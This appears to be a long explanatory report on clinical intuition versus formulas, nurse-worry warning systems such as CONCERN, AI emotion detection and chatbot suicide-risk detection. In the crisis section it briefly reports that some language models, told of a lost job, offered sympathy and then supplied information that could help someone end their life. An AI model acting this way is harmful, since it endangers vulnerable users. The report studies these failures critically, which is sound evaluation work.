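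Gut feeling may still be useful to doctors despite the English result. The adjusted analysis tests whether it adds anything to a full list of symptoms and findings, but nobody adds up that list in a ten-minute consultation. A feeling that only sums up pallor, wheezing and low energy may therefore prompt a doctor to act. For software that does add up the list, the result suggests that also asking about gut feeling may gain little.

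Douw and colleagues turned ward nurses' worry about patients into a score, the Dutch-Early-Nurse-Worry-Indicator-Score. It lists signs such as agitation, a change in breathing, an unexpected course of recovery or the patient's own sense that something is wrong. On surgical wards, adding these signs to a standard score based on vital signs improved prediction of deaths and unplanned transfers to intensive care.

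To identify patients who might need palliative care, doctors sometimes use a simpler method called the surprise question. They ask themselves, "Would I be surprised if this patient died within the next year?" Downar and colleagues pooled studies of the question in 2017 and found that doctors had answered "no" for about 67% of the patients who died and "yes" for about 80% of those who survived. An answer of "no" is therefore a reasonable prompt for a conversation about goals of care, but the method is far too inaccurate to decide anyone's treatment.

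### Evidence that formulas predict better

The case against clinical intuition goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl. In 1954 he reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions by clinicians, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The predicted outcomes ranged from academic success to violence. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

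Later reviews mostly agree, though their results are less dramatic. As Kahneman and Klein report, Grove and colleagues collected 136 comparisons of formulas with clinicians in 2000, most from clinical psychology and medicine. The formulas did better in 63 and the clinicians in 8, with no real difference in the other 65. In a 2006 meta-analysis by Ægisdóttir and colleagues, the formulas also did better, by a small margin on average.

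An experiment by Goldberg in 1970 helps to explain why. He had 29 clinicians judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, then fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. It contained no knowledge that the clinician lacked, but it did better because, unlike a person, it gave the same answer to the same test profile every time.

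Suicide is one of the outcomes clinicians predict worst. Predicting suicide attempts was one of the tasks in Grove and colleagues' review on which formulas beat clinicians by a particularly large margin. Nock and colleagues (2010) gave patients in a psychiatric emergency department a short computer test of how readily they associated themselves with death. The test predicted suicide attempts over the next six months better than the clinicians did.

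Neither of Kahneman and Klein's conditions holds well here. A psychiatrist who follows 300 patients with an annual suicide rate of one in 1,000 will see about one death every three years, which is very little to learn from. Her own actions also make the feedback harder to interpret. If she admits a patient because he worries her and he survives, she can't tell whether she was wrong about him or saved his life. Formulas do better than clinicians but aren't necessarily accurate, because they also have trouble with rare outcomes and weak cues.

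### Why both can be true

Part of the conflict arises because researchers judge experts against different standards. Those who admire experts compare them with other people in the same job, whereas Meehl's successors compare them with the best possible use of the data, so a nurse can easily be much better than a novice and still worse than a formula.

The judgements also differ. A clinician who judges that an infant is ill is assessing a patient in the room and will learn within days whether she was right, whereas a judgement that a man will attempt suicide within a year is a forecast about circumstances that don't exist yet. The same professional may be good at one and poor at the other, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. They cite a 1992 review that sorted professions by whether experience brings skill and put nurses and physicians on both lists. A psychiatrist may notice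 within a minute that a patient is holding something back but have no idea how he will be in six months, and her skill at the first may give her unwarranted confidence in the second.

Noticing a cue and weighing it are separate tasks. Goldberg's clinicians must have picked out useful features of the test profiles, because formulas modelled on their judgments worked, but the clinicians weighed those features inconsistently. No formula could have used the neonatal nurses' cues until somebody had noticed them. This suggests that clinicians should supply observations, including vague ones, and a formula should combine them. That approach works only for common problems, because a formula needs many similar past cases and a measurable outcome. In unusual cases, a human needs to be able to override the formula.

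### Asking clinicians whether they are worried

The simplest way to use intuition is to let worry alone trigger a response. Many hospitals have rapid response teams that will come because a nurse is worried, whatever the vital signs. The nurse shouldn't have to justify the call, because nurses struggle to put such concerns into words. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) describes this difficulty as a barrier to getting help, particularly when the vital signs haven't changed or a risk score is still below its threshold. A compulsory "reason" box on a form would filter out many of the worries that the vital signs don't already cover.

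Doctors don't always act on their own worries either. In the Flemish study, 21 children eventually went into hospital with a serious infection. Doctors had not referred nine of them at the first visit, despite having a gut feeling about four of those nine.

A clinic that uses AI triage could therefore give every member of staff a button that sends a case to a senior clinician. The software's score may add to a worry but should never cancel it, or automation bias will lead staff to drop sound worries because an icon is green. The response to the button has to take little time and effort, since most worries turn out to be false alarms. Among the Flemish children whom doctors had judged not to be seriously ill, 22 out of 23 worries were false alarms. Van den Bruel and colleagues recommend a full examination, advice from someone more experienced and clear instructions to the parents about what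 to watch for. They warn that if inexperienced doctors referred every such child, many families would go to the emergency department unnecessarily.

A nurse's worry can also go into a risk score as a variable alongside pulse and blood pressure. The model learns from past outcomes how much weight to give it, so a worry can tip a borderline case without setting off an alarm each time. The nurse has to record it before she sees the score, because otherwise her answer will partly reflect the score. The drawback is that a weight based on average cases can be too low for an unusual one. If a nurse has a strange feeling about one patient, the model may add only two percentage points to his risk and leave him below the threshold. A clinic that uses worry in a score should therefore keep the button too.

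### Inferring worry from record-keeping

Nurses who are worried about a patient behave differently. For example, they take his pulse more often, or at night when they would normally let him sleep. CONCERN, an early-warning system for hospital wards, estimates a patient's risk from these changes, so nurses don't have to report their worry.

*The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, 2021) describes the design. The software uses the previous 12 hours of records: how often nurses measured vital signs, commented on them and wrote notes; what the notes contained; which drugs nurses gave "as needed" or withheld; and when they did all this. A logistic regression (a formula that adds up weighted factors to estimate a probability) turns these into a score. The developers chose this simple model partly because clinicians wanted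 to understand the score. Staff see a coloured icon in their patient list: green for low risk, yellow for increased risk and red for active deterioration. To avoid too many alerts, the developers set the cut-offs so that 2% to 3% of patients would be red and 20% to 25% yellow.

When tested on past records, CONCERN performed about as well as the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS), a widely used score that gives points for abnormal vital signs, but it detected deterioration 42 hours earlier. Unlike MEWS, CONCERN relies on the fact that a nurse took a measurement rather than on the result.

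Rossetti's team then ran a trial that randomised whole wards, since clinicians who move between patients would otherwise have carried what they learned from the icons into the control group. Control wards gave usual care without the icons. The trial lasted a year and took in more than 60,000 hospital stays on 74 wards (the plan had been 86) in four hospitals. According to Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)*, patients on the CONCERN wards had:

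- a 35.6% lower risk of death
- an 11.2% shorter stay, or more than half a day
- a 7.5% lower risk of sepsis
- a 24.9% higher risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care.

Cutting the risk of death by a third is a very large effect for a coloured icon. The result is hard to dismiss because the trial was large and randomised, and staff who hoped the system would work couldn't easily misrecord a death. Still, the people who built the system also tested it, and first estimates this large often shrink in later trials. A second trial by an outside team would be more useful than any further analysis of this one.

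Unplanned transfers rose, even though the protocol listed them among the bad outcomes that CONCERN was supposed to reduce. They probably rose because staff moved patients sooner and saved some of them. In a follow-up analysis of 54 patients who developed sepsis, those who reached intensive care sooner after their score rose were less likely to die, and everyone transferred after more than 36 hours died. The group was small, though, and the patients transferred late may have differed in other ways. The team also reports that, among patients with unplanned transfers, fewer died if they came from CONCERN wards. But survival among transferred patients would also improve if the icons led staff to transfer some who were less ill, even if this saved no lives. Either way, the extra patients need beds, and Liu, a clinician who reviewed the trial for JournalFeed, would want more intensive care capacity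 before his hospital adopted such a system.

It's also unclear how much of the signal is intuition. Nurses take more measurements when a doctor orders them for a patient everybody knows is ill. In UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, Gleason, a nurse researcher who was not part of the team, points out that nurses may also take a burst of measurements because a relative ran out to find one of them or a medical student asked a question. She adds that charting habits differ between wards and between nurses, and that busy nurses may enter vital signs late. A nurse who is busy because a patient is getting worse could therefore look unconcerned in the data for a while.

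Wan and colleagues tested how much these patterns add to vital signs. They used records of 63,285 intensive care patients from hospitals across the United States to predict death or cardiac arrest 12 hours ahead. (Two leaders of the CONCERN project are among the paper's authors.) Nurses had recorded the heart rate an average of 37.5 times for patients who went on to die or have a cardiac arrest, against 24.7 times for the rest. The F-measure in the table combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into one number:

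| Model | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vital signs (MEWS) | 24% | 12% | 0.16 |
| How often nurses recorded observations | 23% | 19% | 0.19 |
| Both | 28% | 26% | 0.25 |

The two kinds of data together did better than either alone, so nurses' behaviour contains information that the vital signs don't. But even the combined model missed 72% of the patients who deteriorated. It can prompt staff to check on a patient, but a low score is a poor reason to stop worrying about one.

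### When no clinician sees the patient

CONCERN depends on nurses at the bedside. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Rossetti says the system wouldn't work without nurses' decisions and expert opinions in the data. If monitors took every patient's pulse at fixed intervals and software wrote the notes, much of the pattern the system uses would disappear.

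An AI that takes the history removes the clinician at an earlier stage. Barron, writing for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, describes the clinician's brain as "sensor, evidence generator, and interpreter." Discussions of clinical AI tend to focus on the interpreter, but when software conducts the interview by text, the clinic loses the sensor too. A doctor can see that a child is pale and doesn't laugh, while a parent filling in a form reports only what she has noticed and thinks worth mentioning, or what the software asks about.

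The man with cancer who doesn't want to be a burden might leave the intake assistant with a tidy summary of pain at night, poor sleep and a daughter who helps at home. A nurse taking the same history in person might notice that he has lost weight since the spring, or that he glances at his daughter before he answers. No questionnaire would have asked about the glance, and a physician supervising the chat over a shared screen won't see it, because she gets the same text as the software.

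Parents can convey some worry in writing, such as by typing that this illness is different from the others. An assistant can ask about this directly and pass a "yes" to a clinician without demanding reasons. Since the emergency department study found that parental concern had little prognostic value, a "yes" should lead to a phone call rather than an ambulance. The assistant could similarly ask adult patients whether they are worried about anything it hasn't asked about.

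Software might also develop this kind of recognition, since it is good at finding patterns across many cases. The same two conditions would apply. Intake software that never receives the outcomes is in the same position as the psychiatrist, however many patients it has questioned. Its developers could fix this by linking its conversations to later diagnoses, but it would still learn only about cues that patients put into words. Meanwhile, doctors who no longer take histories get less practice.

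To keep some of the clinical intuition that software triage would otherwise lose, a clinic could have a nurse see or ring each patient for two minutes before the software's decision takes effect. The nurse would record whether she was worried about the patient before she read the summary. For 100 patients a day, this would take more than three hours of her time, which is a lot if the software was meant to save time. A clinic that can't spare those hours could limit the checks to patients who can't describe their own condition, such as small children and people who are confused, because a typed history leaves out the most about them.

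## Reading emotion from words, voice and face

Giving the software a microphone and a camera is an obvious remedy for what a typed history leaves out. Programs said to read emotions in faces are already being used or tested for clinical diagnosis, among other purposes, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*. Other programs analyze the voice for signs of depression. Whether such programs would help an intake assistant depends on what they have been trained to predict, which is often not what the patient feels.

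### How a detector works

Detectors for all three channels work in much the same way. The software reduces text, sound or video to features, which are numbers that describe the input. A model then turns the features into an output, such as the category "sad" or a depression score. Developers train the model on labelled examples, and it learns which features tend to go with which label.

Early programs for reading emotion in text mostly counted emotional words. A language model represents each word in context, so it can distinguish "I'm dying to see her" from "I'm dying". It also needs no special training, since a researcher can give it a list of emotions and ask which ones a passage expresses.

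*Speech analysis and speech emotion recognition in mental disease* describes vocal features such as pitch, energy, jitter and shimmer (small irregularities in pitch and loudness), and coefficients that summarise the balance of low and high frequencies. Some newer systems learn features directly from the raw sound.

For faces, researchers often use the Facial Action Coding System, which numbers visible movements. Movement 4 lowers the brows, for example, and movement 12 pulls up the corners of the lips. Software can identify the movements and then convert the combination into an emotion. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett et al., 2019) reports that, in the first step, software agreed with expert human coders more than 90% of the time on well-lit, posed faces seen from the front. In a 2017 contest between 38 algorithms on everyday images, accuracy fell below 83%. Newer software is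 probably better, but even perfect coding would identify only the movements, such as lowered brows. The model still depends on its labels to convert those movements into an emotion such as "sad".

### What the labels measure

The label in an emotion database can come from a pose. A picture of an actor asked to look frightened is labelled "fear" even if the actor felt none. Onlookers can also choose the label by watching a clip or reading a message and voting on what the person felt. The label can be a questionnaire score, such as the PHQ-8, which adds up eight symptoms of depression on a scale from 0 to 24. It can also come from the person saying what they felt.

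Onlookers' judgments, questionnaire scores and a person's own account of their feelings can all differ. When the man with cancer writes that he doesn't want to be a burden, onlookers might label his emotion as sadness. His questionnaire might show mild depression, mainly because pain ruins his sleep. If asked, he might say he feels guilty. A program that matched the onlookers 95% of the time would predict what strangers think he feels, but it might be wrong every time about what he actually feels.

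Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, measured this gap. They had 123 social media users upload 729 of their own posts and mark which of 27 emotions, if any, each post expressed. Other people and five language models then labelled the same posts. Averaged across emotions, their results were:

| Who labelled the post | Author's emotions found | Labels the author agreed with | F-measure |
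|---|---|---|---|
| People of the author's age group, sex and race | 29% | 38% | 0.32 |
| People who differed on at least two of these | 24% | 36% | 0.28 |
| Language models | 50% | 38% | 0.40 |

The models did better than the humans because they found more of the emotions. The emotions they named were no more likely to be correct, and for grief and sadness, people similar to the author did as well as the models or better. The models also agreed with one another more than the human raters did, so a developer who had only the models' labels might have assumed they were accurate. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may have improved.

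The author's own label isn't perfect either, because some people can't put their feelings into words, and these authors were labelling posts up to a year old. But Barrett and colleagues explain that no measurement of the body or brain reliably distinguishes one emotion from another, so none can show whether a label is right. Skin conductance, for example, can rise or fall during anger. A patient's own account is therefore usually the best label a clinic has for how he feels.

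### The dispute over faces

Barrett and colleagues dispute what they call the common view, that each basic emotion has its own facial expression, so people scowl when angry and pout when sad. They cite a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, in which the expected expression appeared in 22% of emotional episodes on average. Software that relied only on these expressions and recognised them perfectly would therefore have a sensitivity of about 22%. Its specificity is unknown, because most studies don't report how often the same expression appears without the emotion.

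Smiles can mislead anyone trying to read emotion from a face. Of 55 judo fighters who had just won a match, only eight produced the smile that supposedly indicates genuine happiness, and all eight did so while interacting with someone. A patient may likewise smile at a doctor out of politeness. Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements* also describes an analysis in which actors portrayed the same emotion with a variety of faces.

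*Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (2021) updates Durán and Fernández-Dols's earlier meta-analysis. People showed the complete predicted expression in 13% of emotional episodes, and a complete or partial one in 23%. The correlation between how strongly people said they felt an emotion and how strongly their faces showed it was 0.30. Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the six basic emotions do not reliably come with their predicted expressions.

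Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. They noted that the association is larger than 76% of those in earlier meta-analyses in personality and social psychology, and argued that it would be larger still if the review had not left out some relevant studies. So the two sides mostly disagree about what counts as a strong link. A correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that feelings affect faces, but it accounts for only 9% of the variation, which is far too little to tell a clinician how one patient feels.

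A better reply is that the six textbook faces are the wrong thing to test. *Mapping the Passions*, published alongside Barrett and colleagues' review, argues that people distinguish dozens of emotions, often blended, and express them through face, body and voice together. Machine learning on large datasets might find patterns that the textbook leaves out. This could well be true, and Barrett and colleagues also say that faces carry information whose meaning depends on context. But someone still has to show that a particular product extracts that information from patients. There is also a commercial interest, since Hume AI, which sells audio analysis, lists a later paper from this line of research among its publications.

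Recent tests comparing software's readings with people's own reports suggest that software is best at recognising happiness, the emotion a clinic least needs to detect. In *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions*, Korean adults watched emotional videos. Their ratings of their own joy correlated strongly with the software's positive scores, but their ratings of sadness didn't correlate significantly with its negative scores, perhaps because the videos produced only faint expressions. *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing’s detection of emotion–behavior relationships* had better results in one group, with correlations of 0.87 for happiness and 0.55 for sadness. The software's estimates of arousal in that group still didn't correlate significantly with what people reported.

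People aren't good at reading spontaneous facial expressions either. *A Review of 25 Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expression Databases* gives typical success rates of 15% to 65% for human observers classifying them, and 50% to 70% for software. However, someone who knows that the patient's wife died in March has more information than the face alone provides.

### Hearing depression in a voice

Listening to the voice is more promising. People with depression tend to speak more slowly and quietly, with longer pauses and less variation in pitch. *Voice-Based Screening of Depression and Anxiety Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning* (Muntean-Codrea, Nemeș and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 evaluations of voice-based detectors that used clinicians' assessments as labels, all but one for depression. Sixteen reported an AUC, the probability that the detector scores a random person with the condition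 higher than a random person without it. The median was 0.86, where 0.5 is chance.

This probably overstates how well the detectors work. Half the evaluations had 118 participants or fewer, and only 12 of the 37 tried the detector on a separately collected group. Three took place in an ordinary clinical or community setting. The reviewers had already excluded 32 evaluations that mixed clips from the same speaker into the training and test data, which lets a model succeed by recognising the person. Many studies also compare patients with healthy volunteers, which is easier than picking out the depressed patients in a cancer clinic, where people may speak slowly because they're exhausted or taking opioids.

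Karlin, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System*, used recordings of 2,007 phone calls between members of a US health plan and its case managers. Annotators removed the part of each call in which the case manager asked the PHQ questions. One model analysed the sound, another analysed the words, and the software combined their estimates. On 671 calls whose scores the analysts hadn't seen, the AUC was between 0.79 and 0.83, depending on the cut-off for depression.

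The software's estimates of the PHQ-8 score were off by 4.1 points on average. Since the scores had a standard deviation of 6.0, guessing the average for everyone would have been off by roughly 5 points. So although the software could rank callers by severity fairly well, it was poor at estimating how depressed any one of them was. Ellipsis Health ran the analysis of its own software, and the test calls came from the same health plan as the calls used to develop it. The callers were talking to human case managers, many of them licensed mental health professionals, whose questions and silences affected what the callers said, so a chatbot might elicit less.

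Software may need little speech to detect signs of depression. In *ML-based detection of depressive profile through voice analysis in WhatsApp™ audio messages*, Brazilians described their week or counted from one to ten, and the researchers claim accuracy comparable to that of standard questionnaires. They acknowledge that their sample lacked diversity.

Even a validated depression detector would give clinicians only part of the emotional information they need. The PHQ-8 measures depressive symptoms over the past two weeks, but a clinician breaking bad news needs to know whether the last sentence frightened the patient. A patient may be terrified or quite calm about a scan, whether or not they are depressed.

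### Patients whom detectors may misread

Language is the clearest problem for voice detectors. Chinese recordings made up 62% of the evaluations in Muntean-Codrea and colleagues' review, and performance dropped substantially in the one evaluation that tested a detector across languages. The meaning of a facial expression can also differ between cultures. Barrett and colleagues describe research in which Trobriand Islanders and Maori read the wide-eyed, gasping face, the textbook expression of fear, as a threat. A triage system that confused the two could treat a frightened patient as an aggressive one.

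The evidence on age is less clear. *Weak subjective–facial coherence as a possible emotional coping in older adults* lists many studies that found older people's faces as expressive as younger people's, some that found them less expressive and a few that found them more expressive. Karlin and colleagues found broadly similar performance across age groups, sexes and levels of social disadvantage. Their measure of agreement with the PHQ-8 ranged from 0.44 to 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement.

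Disability may matter more. *Mismatching Expressions* found that autistic people's expressions can be more or less intense than other people's, depending on the part of the face, so a detector trained on non-autistic faces may misread them. Parkinson's disease can stiffen the face and make the voice quiet and monotonous, and software for detecting depression uses these same signs. A clinic should test a detector on such patients before relying on it for them, because a detector can perform well on average and still not work at all for one group.

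### Emotional intelligence on paper

Language models do very well on written tests of emotional intelligence. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five tests designed for humans. The models averaged 81%, while the people in the original validation studies averaged 56%. In one question, test-takers choose whether a man most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness when an unpleasant supervisor leaves his workplace. Others ask what to do, for instance when a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before your meeting.

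Some of these questions may have been in the models' training data, since several of the tests are publicly available. But ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions of the tests that human participants found about as difficult as the originals, which would be hard to do from memory alone. The human comparison groups were mainly students, university staff and online workers, so the result doesn't show that the models outperform nurses. Still, the evidence strongly suggests that language models now have knowledge about emotions.

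But whoever wrote the test question has already picked out what matters. The description contains little beyond the relevant facts, the reader knows there is an emotion to find, and the right answer is on the list. When the man with cancer mentions his daughter, nothing marks that sentence as more important than the forty others about pain and tablets. The assistant has to notice it, decide whether to ask about it now, and ask in a way he can answer. The man in the test also has no reason to hide his relief, whereas a patient may fear that honesty will upset his family or make him lose his treatment.

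A fairer test would have models interview actors, some of whom are scripted to have a worry that they reveal only if asked about it properly. It would score each model on the share of worries it uncovered and on how often it pressed actors who had nothing to reveal.

### How often clinicians respond

Software should be compared with real clinicians, who often miss patients' emotions. *The Use of Expectancy and Empathy When Communicating With Patients* examined 45 consultations about advanced breast cancer. Clinicians expressed understanding of the patient's emotions in 64% of consultations, explored those emotions in 36% and named an emotion in 9%. When one patient asked whether her current therapy would be enough to extend her life, the oncologist laughed loudly and called it a difficult question.

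These figures count consultations, so a clinician who responded to one opening and missed five others still counts as having responded. In *Missed Opportunities for Interval Empathy in Lung Cancer Communication*, Morse, Edwardsen and Gordon (2008) counted each opening and found that doctors responded with empathy to 39 of 384, or 10%.

Studies of this kind can make clinicians look better or worse than they are. *Examining the role of pre‐visit anxiety on patient uncertainty* counts only statements that directly express an emotion, so it may leave out hints that nobody picks up. *Concerns voiced by patients and GPs’ responses during psychosocial visits* excluded consultations in which the doctor hadn't recognised a psychosocial problem, and doctors probably missed the most in those. Studies can also record a miss when a doctor notices that a patient is afraid but decides to say nothing yet,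 or responds to a written message by phone. *Defining and Assessing Empathic Communication in Patient Portal Secure Messages* therefore took 30 emotional messages without a direct reply and searched the next 48 hours of each patient's record for calls, appointments and prescriptions.

A language model that checks every line equally closely could probably flag more explicit statements of fear than most doctors acknowledge. Clinics could make this improvement now by running the model over transcripts and showing clinicians the statements they didn't acknowledge. But success with explicit statements would be weak evidence that the model would also do better with patients who only hint at their fear.

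### Feelings that patients don't state

Outside a crisis, a label such as "fear" is rarely enough to act on. A patient may be afraid of dying, of the scanner or of the bill, and each fear needs help from a different person. The assistant has to ask what he's afraid of, so its reading of his emotions only needs to be good enough to show roughly when to ask.

Grief can look like depression on a questionnaire, because both disturb sleep and appetite. People can also express grief by asking a medical question. *Characteristics of Physician Empathetic Statements During Pediatric Intensive Care Conferences* describes parents of critically ill children who responded to a doctor's sympathy by crying or talking about their fears, and others who ignored it and went on discussing treatment. Software that classified the parents who kept discussing treatment as composed could be badly wrong.

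Shame mostly shows in what people leave out. Li and colleagues' list of 27 emotions includes embarrassment and remorse but not shame, so no one could have chosen it. Some people disclose more to software than to a person, so asking plainly about drinking is likely to work better than trying to infer shame from pauses.

Ambivalence about treatment is hard to capture in a single label, because the patient wants two incompatible things. If three observers see hope and two see dread, a majority vote labels him hopeful and the dread goes unrecorded. His behaviour may be more informative, for example if he books chemotherapy, cancels it and books it again. An assistant with access to the appointment system could tell a nurse about this without guessing at his feelings.

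An emotion detector can miss pressure from relatives because pressure isn't an emotion. A woman who agrees to surgery because her sons insist may sound calm, and a detector might correctly classify her as calm. Karlin and colleagues excluded calls with a third speaker, so their results don't show how the software performs when a son is on the line. The clinic needs to arrange for someone to talk with her alone.

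Patients who hide their symptoms also make the labels unreliable. If a caller in Karlin and colleagues' study hid her symptoms from the case manager, the study recorded a low PHQ-8 score, and software that detected distress in her voice would have been marked wrong. A model trained to match self-reports will learn to miss the symptoms people hide. Comparing words, voice and face might help, since a flat voice saying "fine" is a reason to look again, but a cold, an accent or Parkinson's disease could produce the same mismatch.

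When there is a mismatch, asking another question is safer than recording that the patient is distressed. People say "fine" when asked how they are, but that doesn't answer a specific question such as "What was the worst part of yesterday?" If the man with cancer, who wrote earlier that pain kept him up all night, still says that nothing was wrong, a nurse should ring him.

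## Detecting suicide risk and other crises in conversation

A crisis detector has a narrower task than a program that reads emotions. It only needs to tell whether what the man with cancer writes suggests that he might harm himself, not whether he feels guilty or sad. Most clinicians would also agree on the minimum response, which is to ask him about self-harm and tell him where he can get immediate help.

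Until recently, chatbots often failed to detect a crisis even when the danger was plain. *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (Moen, 2026) reports that Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski tested 29 mental-health chatbots in 2025, and none met a full standard for responding to a crisis. The same year, a Stanford team told language models about a lost job and then asked a factual question whose answer could help someone to end their life. Some models expressed sympathy about the job and then supplied the information (Undark, *Researchers Weigh the Use of AI for Mental Health*, 2025). Newer systems do much better when people say openly that they are in danger, but many people at risk never say so.

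### How a layered detector works

Ash is a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the two systems Ash runs side by side to check for suicide risk and self-injury.

One is the conversational model itself, which Slingshot trained on de-identified psychotherapy data and then on examples annotated by experts. When the model rates the risk as high enough, its reply includes a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States.

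The other system reads only what the user types and has no access to the model's replies. It works in three steps:

1. A fast classifier turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar messages get similar numbers. Slingshot tuned this classifier for high recall (another word for sensitivity), so it also flags many harmless messages.
2. A slower language model checks the flagged messages and throws out the false alarms.
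3. If the risk is confirmed, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and ways to reach a human. For up to five more turns, it also monitors Ash's replies more closely.

The checking step costs some sensitivity, because a message has to get past both the classifier and the verifier. Suppose the classifier catches 98% of real cases and the verifier keeps 90% of those. Together they catch 88% and miss 12%. Running the conversational model alongside them has the opposite effect, since either system can produce a crisis number. If the model misses 5% of cases, independently of the banner system, both fail in only 0.6%. (These percentages are invented, and the two systems probably miss some of the same vague remarks, so the benefit would be smaller in practice.)

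The separation also lets the banner appear while the conversation continues normally, for example when someone mentions a suicide attempt from years ago. Either way, the user gets a referral, and nobody from Slingshot takes over the chat.

Moen, who writes for an app maker, reports that one consumer health chatbot showed its crisis banner in only 4 of 14 test cases involving suicidal thoughts. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 8% to 58%, but even 58% would be poor for a safety feature. When no banner appeared, the chatbot may still have responded to the danger by giving a crisis number in its written reply, which Ash's records show can happen often.

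### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

Stamatis and colleagues examined 10,000 Ash conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share their data. A separate language model checked each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-injury. If the model flagged a conversation that Ash's classifier system had not, two clinical psychologists read it, and a third settled any disagreement.

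| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's runs needed to flag a session | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Sessions the judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Also caught by Ash's classifier system | 300 | 156 |
| Left for the psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Psychologists confirmed a risk | 45 | 35 |
| Ash's model had given crisis resources | 42 | 35 |
| No crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

The psychologists found no case of suicide risk in which crisis resources were missing. All three failures concerned self-injury. The reported failure rate of 0.38% is those three failures divided by the 800 sessions that the judge flagged.

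The classifier system would have done much worse alone. It missed 80 sessions with a confirmed risk, which is at least 15% of the real cases among those the judge flagged. The share would be higher if some of the 456 sessions it caught weren't real cases. The conversational model made up for 77 of these misses. One user, for example, had explained a private code in which shapes and colours stood for thoughts of self-harm and how close they were to acting on them. When the user later wrote only in code, the classifier flagged nothing, but the conversational model interpreted the code and offered crisis resources.

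The three failures are not clear-cut. In one, the session's last message was from the user and contained an abbreviation that probably meant self-harm. In another, Ash persuaded the user to contact someone they knew but gave no hotline number. In the third, Ash talked the user through an urge to self-injure, also without giving a number, and the user wrote afterwards that the urge had gone. A therapist might prefer either of the last two responses to a banner. The audit counted them as failures because it checked only for crisis resources. For the same reason, it counted a session as a success even if the user never read the banner.

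### Why the true failure rate is probably higher

The psychologists found no risk in 264 of the 800 sessions. Excluding those sessions raises the failure rate to 0.56% (3 of 536) overall and to 0.87% for September alone.

A bigger problem is that no psychologist read the 19,200 sessions that the judge didn't flag. The judge, the verifier and the conversational model are all language models, so if one of them misses a vague remark, the other two may well miss it too. The audit would then have counted the session as free of risk. If this happened in one in 1,000 of the unread sessions, there were 22 failures instead of three. Stamatis and colleagues therefore call their estimate a lower bound.

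The rule for sending sessions to the psychologists also changed, from at least one flag in four runs in September to at least three in December. The stricter rule saved work, since 84% of the sessions that psychologists read in September contained no risk, compared with 49% in December. But it dropped the sessions that the judge flagged in only one or two runs, presumably the ambiguous ones. The lack of failures in December therefore doesn't show that Ash had improved, because under the stricter rule the psychologists might never have read the three sessions with failures in September.

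Four of the study's six authors, including the first, work for Slingshot AI, so the company had a say in what counted as a failure. That isn't a reason to dismiss the figures, and the company deserves credit for publishing them. The audit didn't measure false alarms, and Stamatis and colleagues warn that the results could differ for people who have acute psychosis or mania, or who have just left a psychiatric hospital.

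### Testing with simulated patients

A simulated patient avoids the main weakness of the audit, because whoever wrote the case knows whether it includes a risk. Developers can also test each model on the same case before any real patient uses the model.

VERA-MH, an open-source test from the mental health company Spring Health, starts with ten patient profiles written by clinicians. Each describes the person's background, symptoms, level of suicide risk and how openly they talk about it. One language model plays the patient, and the chatbot under test replies. A third model rates the chatbot on whether it detects a possible risk, confirms it by asking, guides the person to human care, converses supportively and keeps to the limits of AI. The worst thing the chatbot does on each of these five points decides that rating, so good replies can't make up for a dangerous one.

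In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) checked the judge's ratings against those of clinicians. They generated 90 conversations of up to 20 turns with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Three clinicians from a team of six rated each conversation without knowing which chatbot had taken part. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between the judge and the clinicians' majority view. Researchers often treat 0.70 as the minimum for reliable ratings.

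These figures are good, but the clinicians sometimes disagreed sharply. The three clinicians weren't unanimous in a quarter of the ratings, and when two of them disagreed, the most common combination was "best practice" from one and "high potential for harm" from the other. The language model serving as judge caught only 77% to 85% of what clinicians rated as potentially harmful, depending on which model was used. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health. The researchers also work there and hold equity in the company. Clinicians with the same employer and training may agree more than outsiders would.

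*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) is much larger. It tested 33 models on 200 cases involving suicide, self-harm, domestic violence, substance misuse, several of these at once, or no risk. Varying the models' instructions and the amount of computation before each reply produced 125 configurations. The judge matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of 6,751 items, while pairs of clinicians agreed on 89.4%. These percentages look better than VERA-MH's partly because they don't correct for chance. If almost every chatbot passes an item, two raters who each answer "yes" most of the time will usually agree by chance alone.

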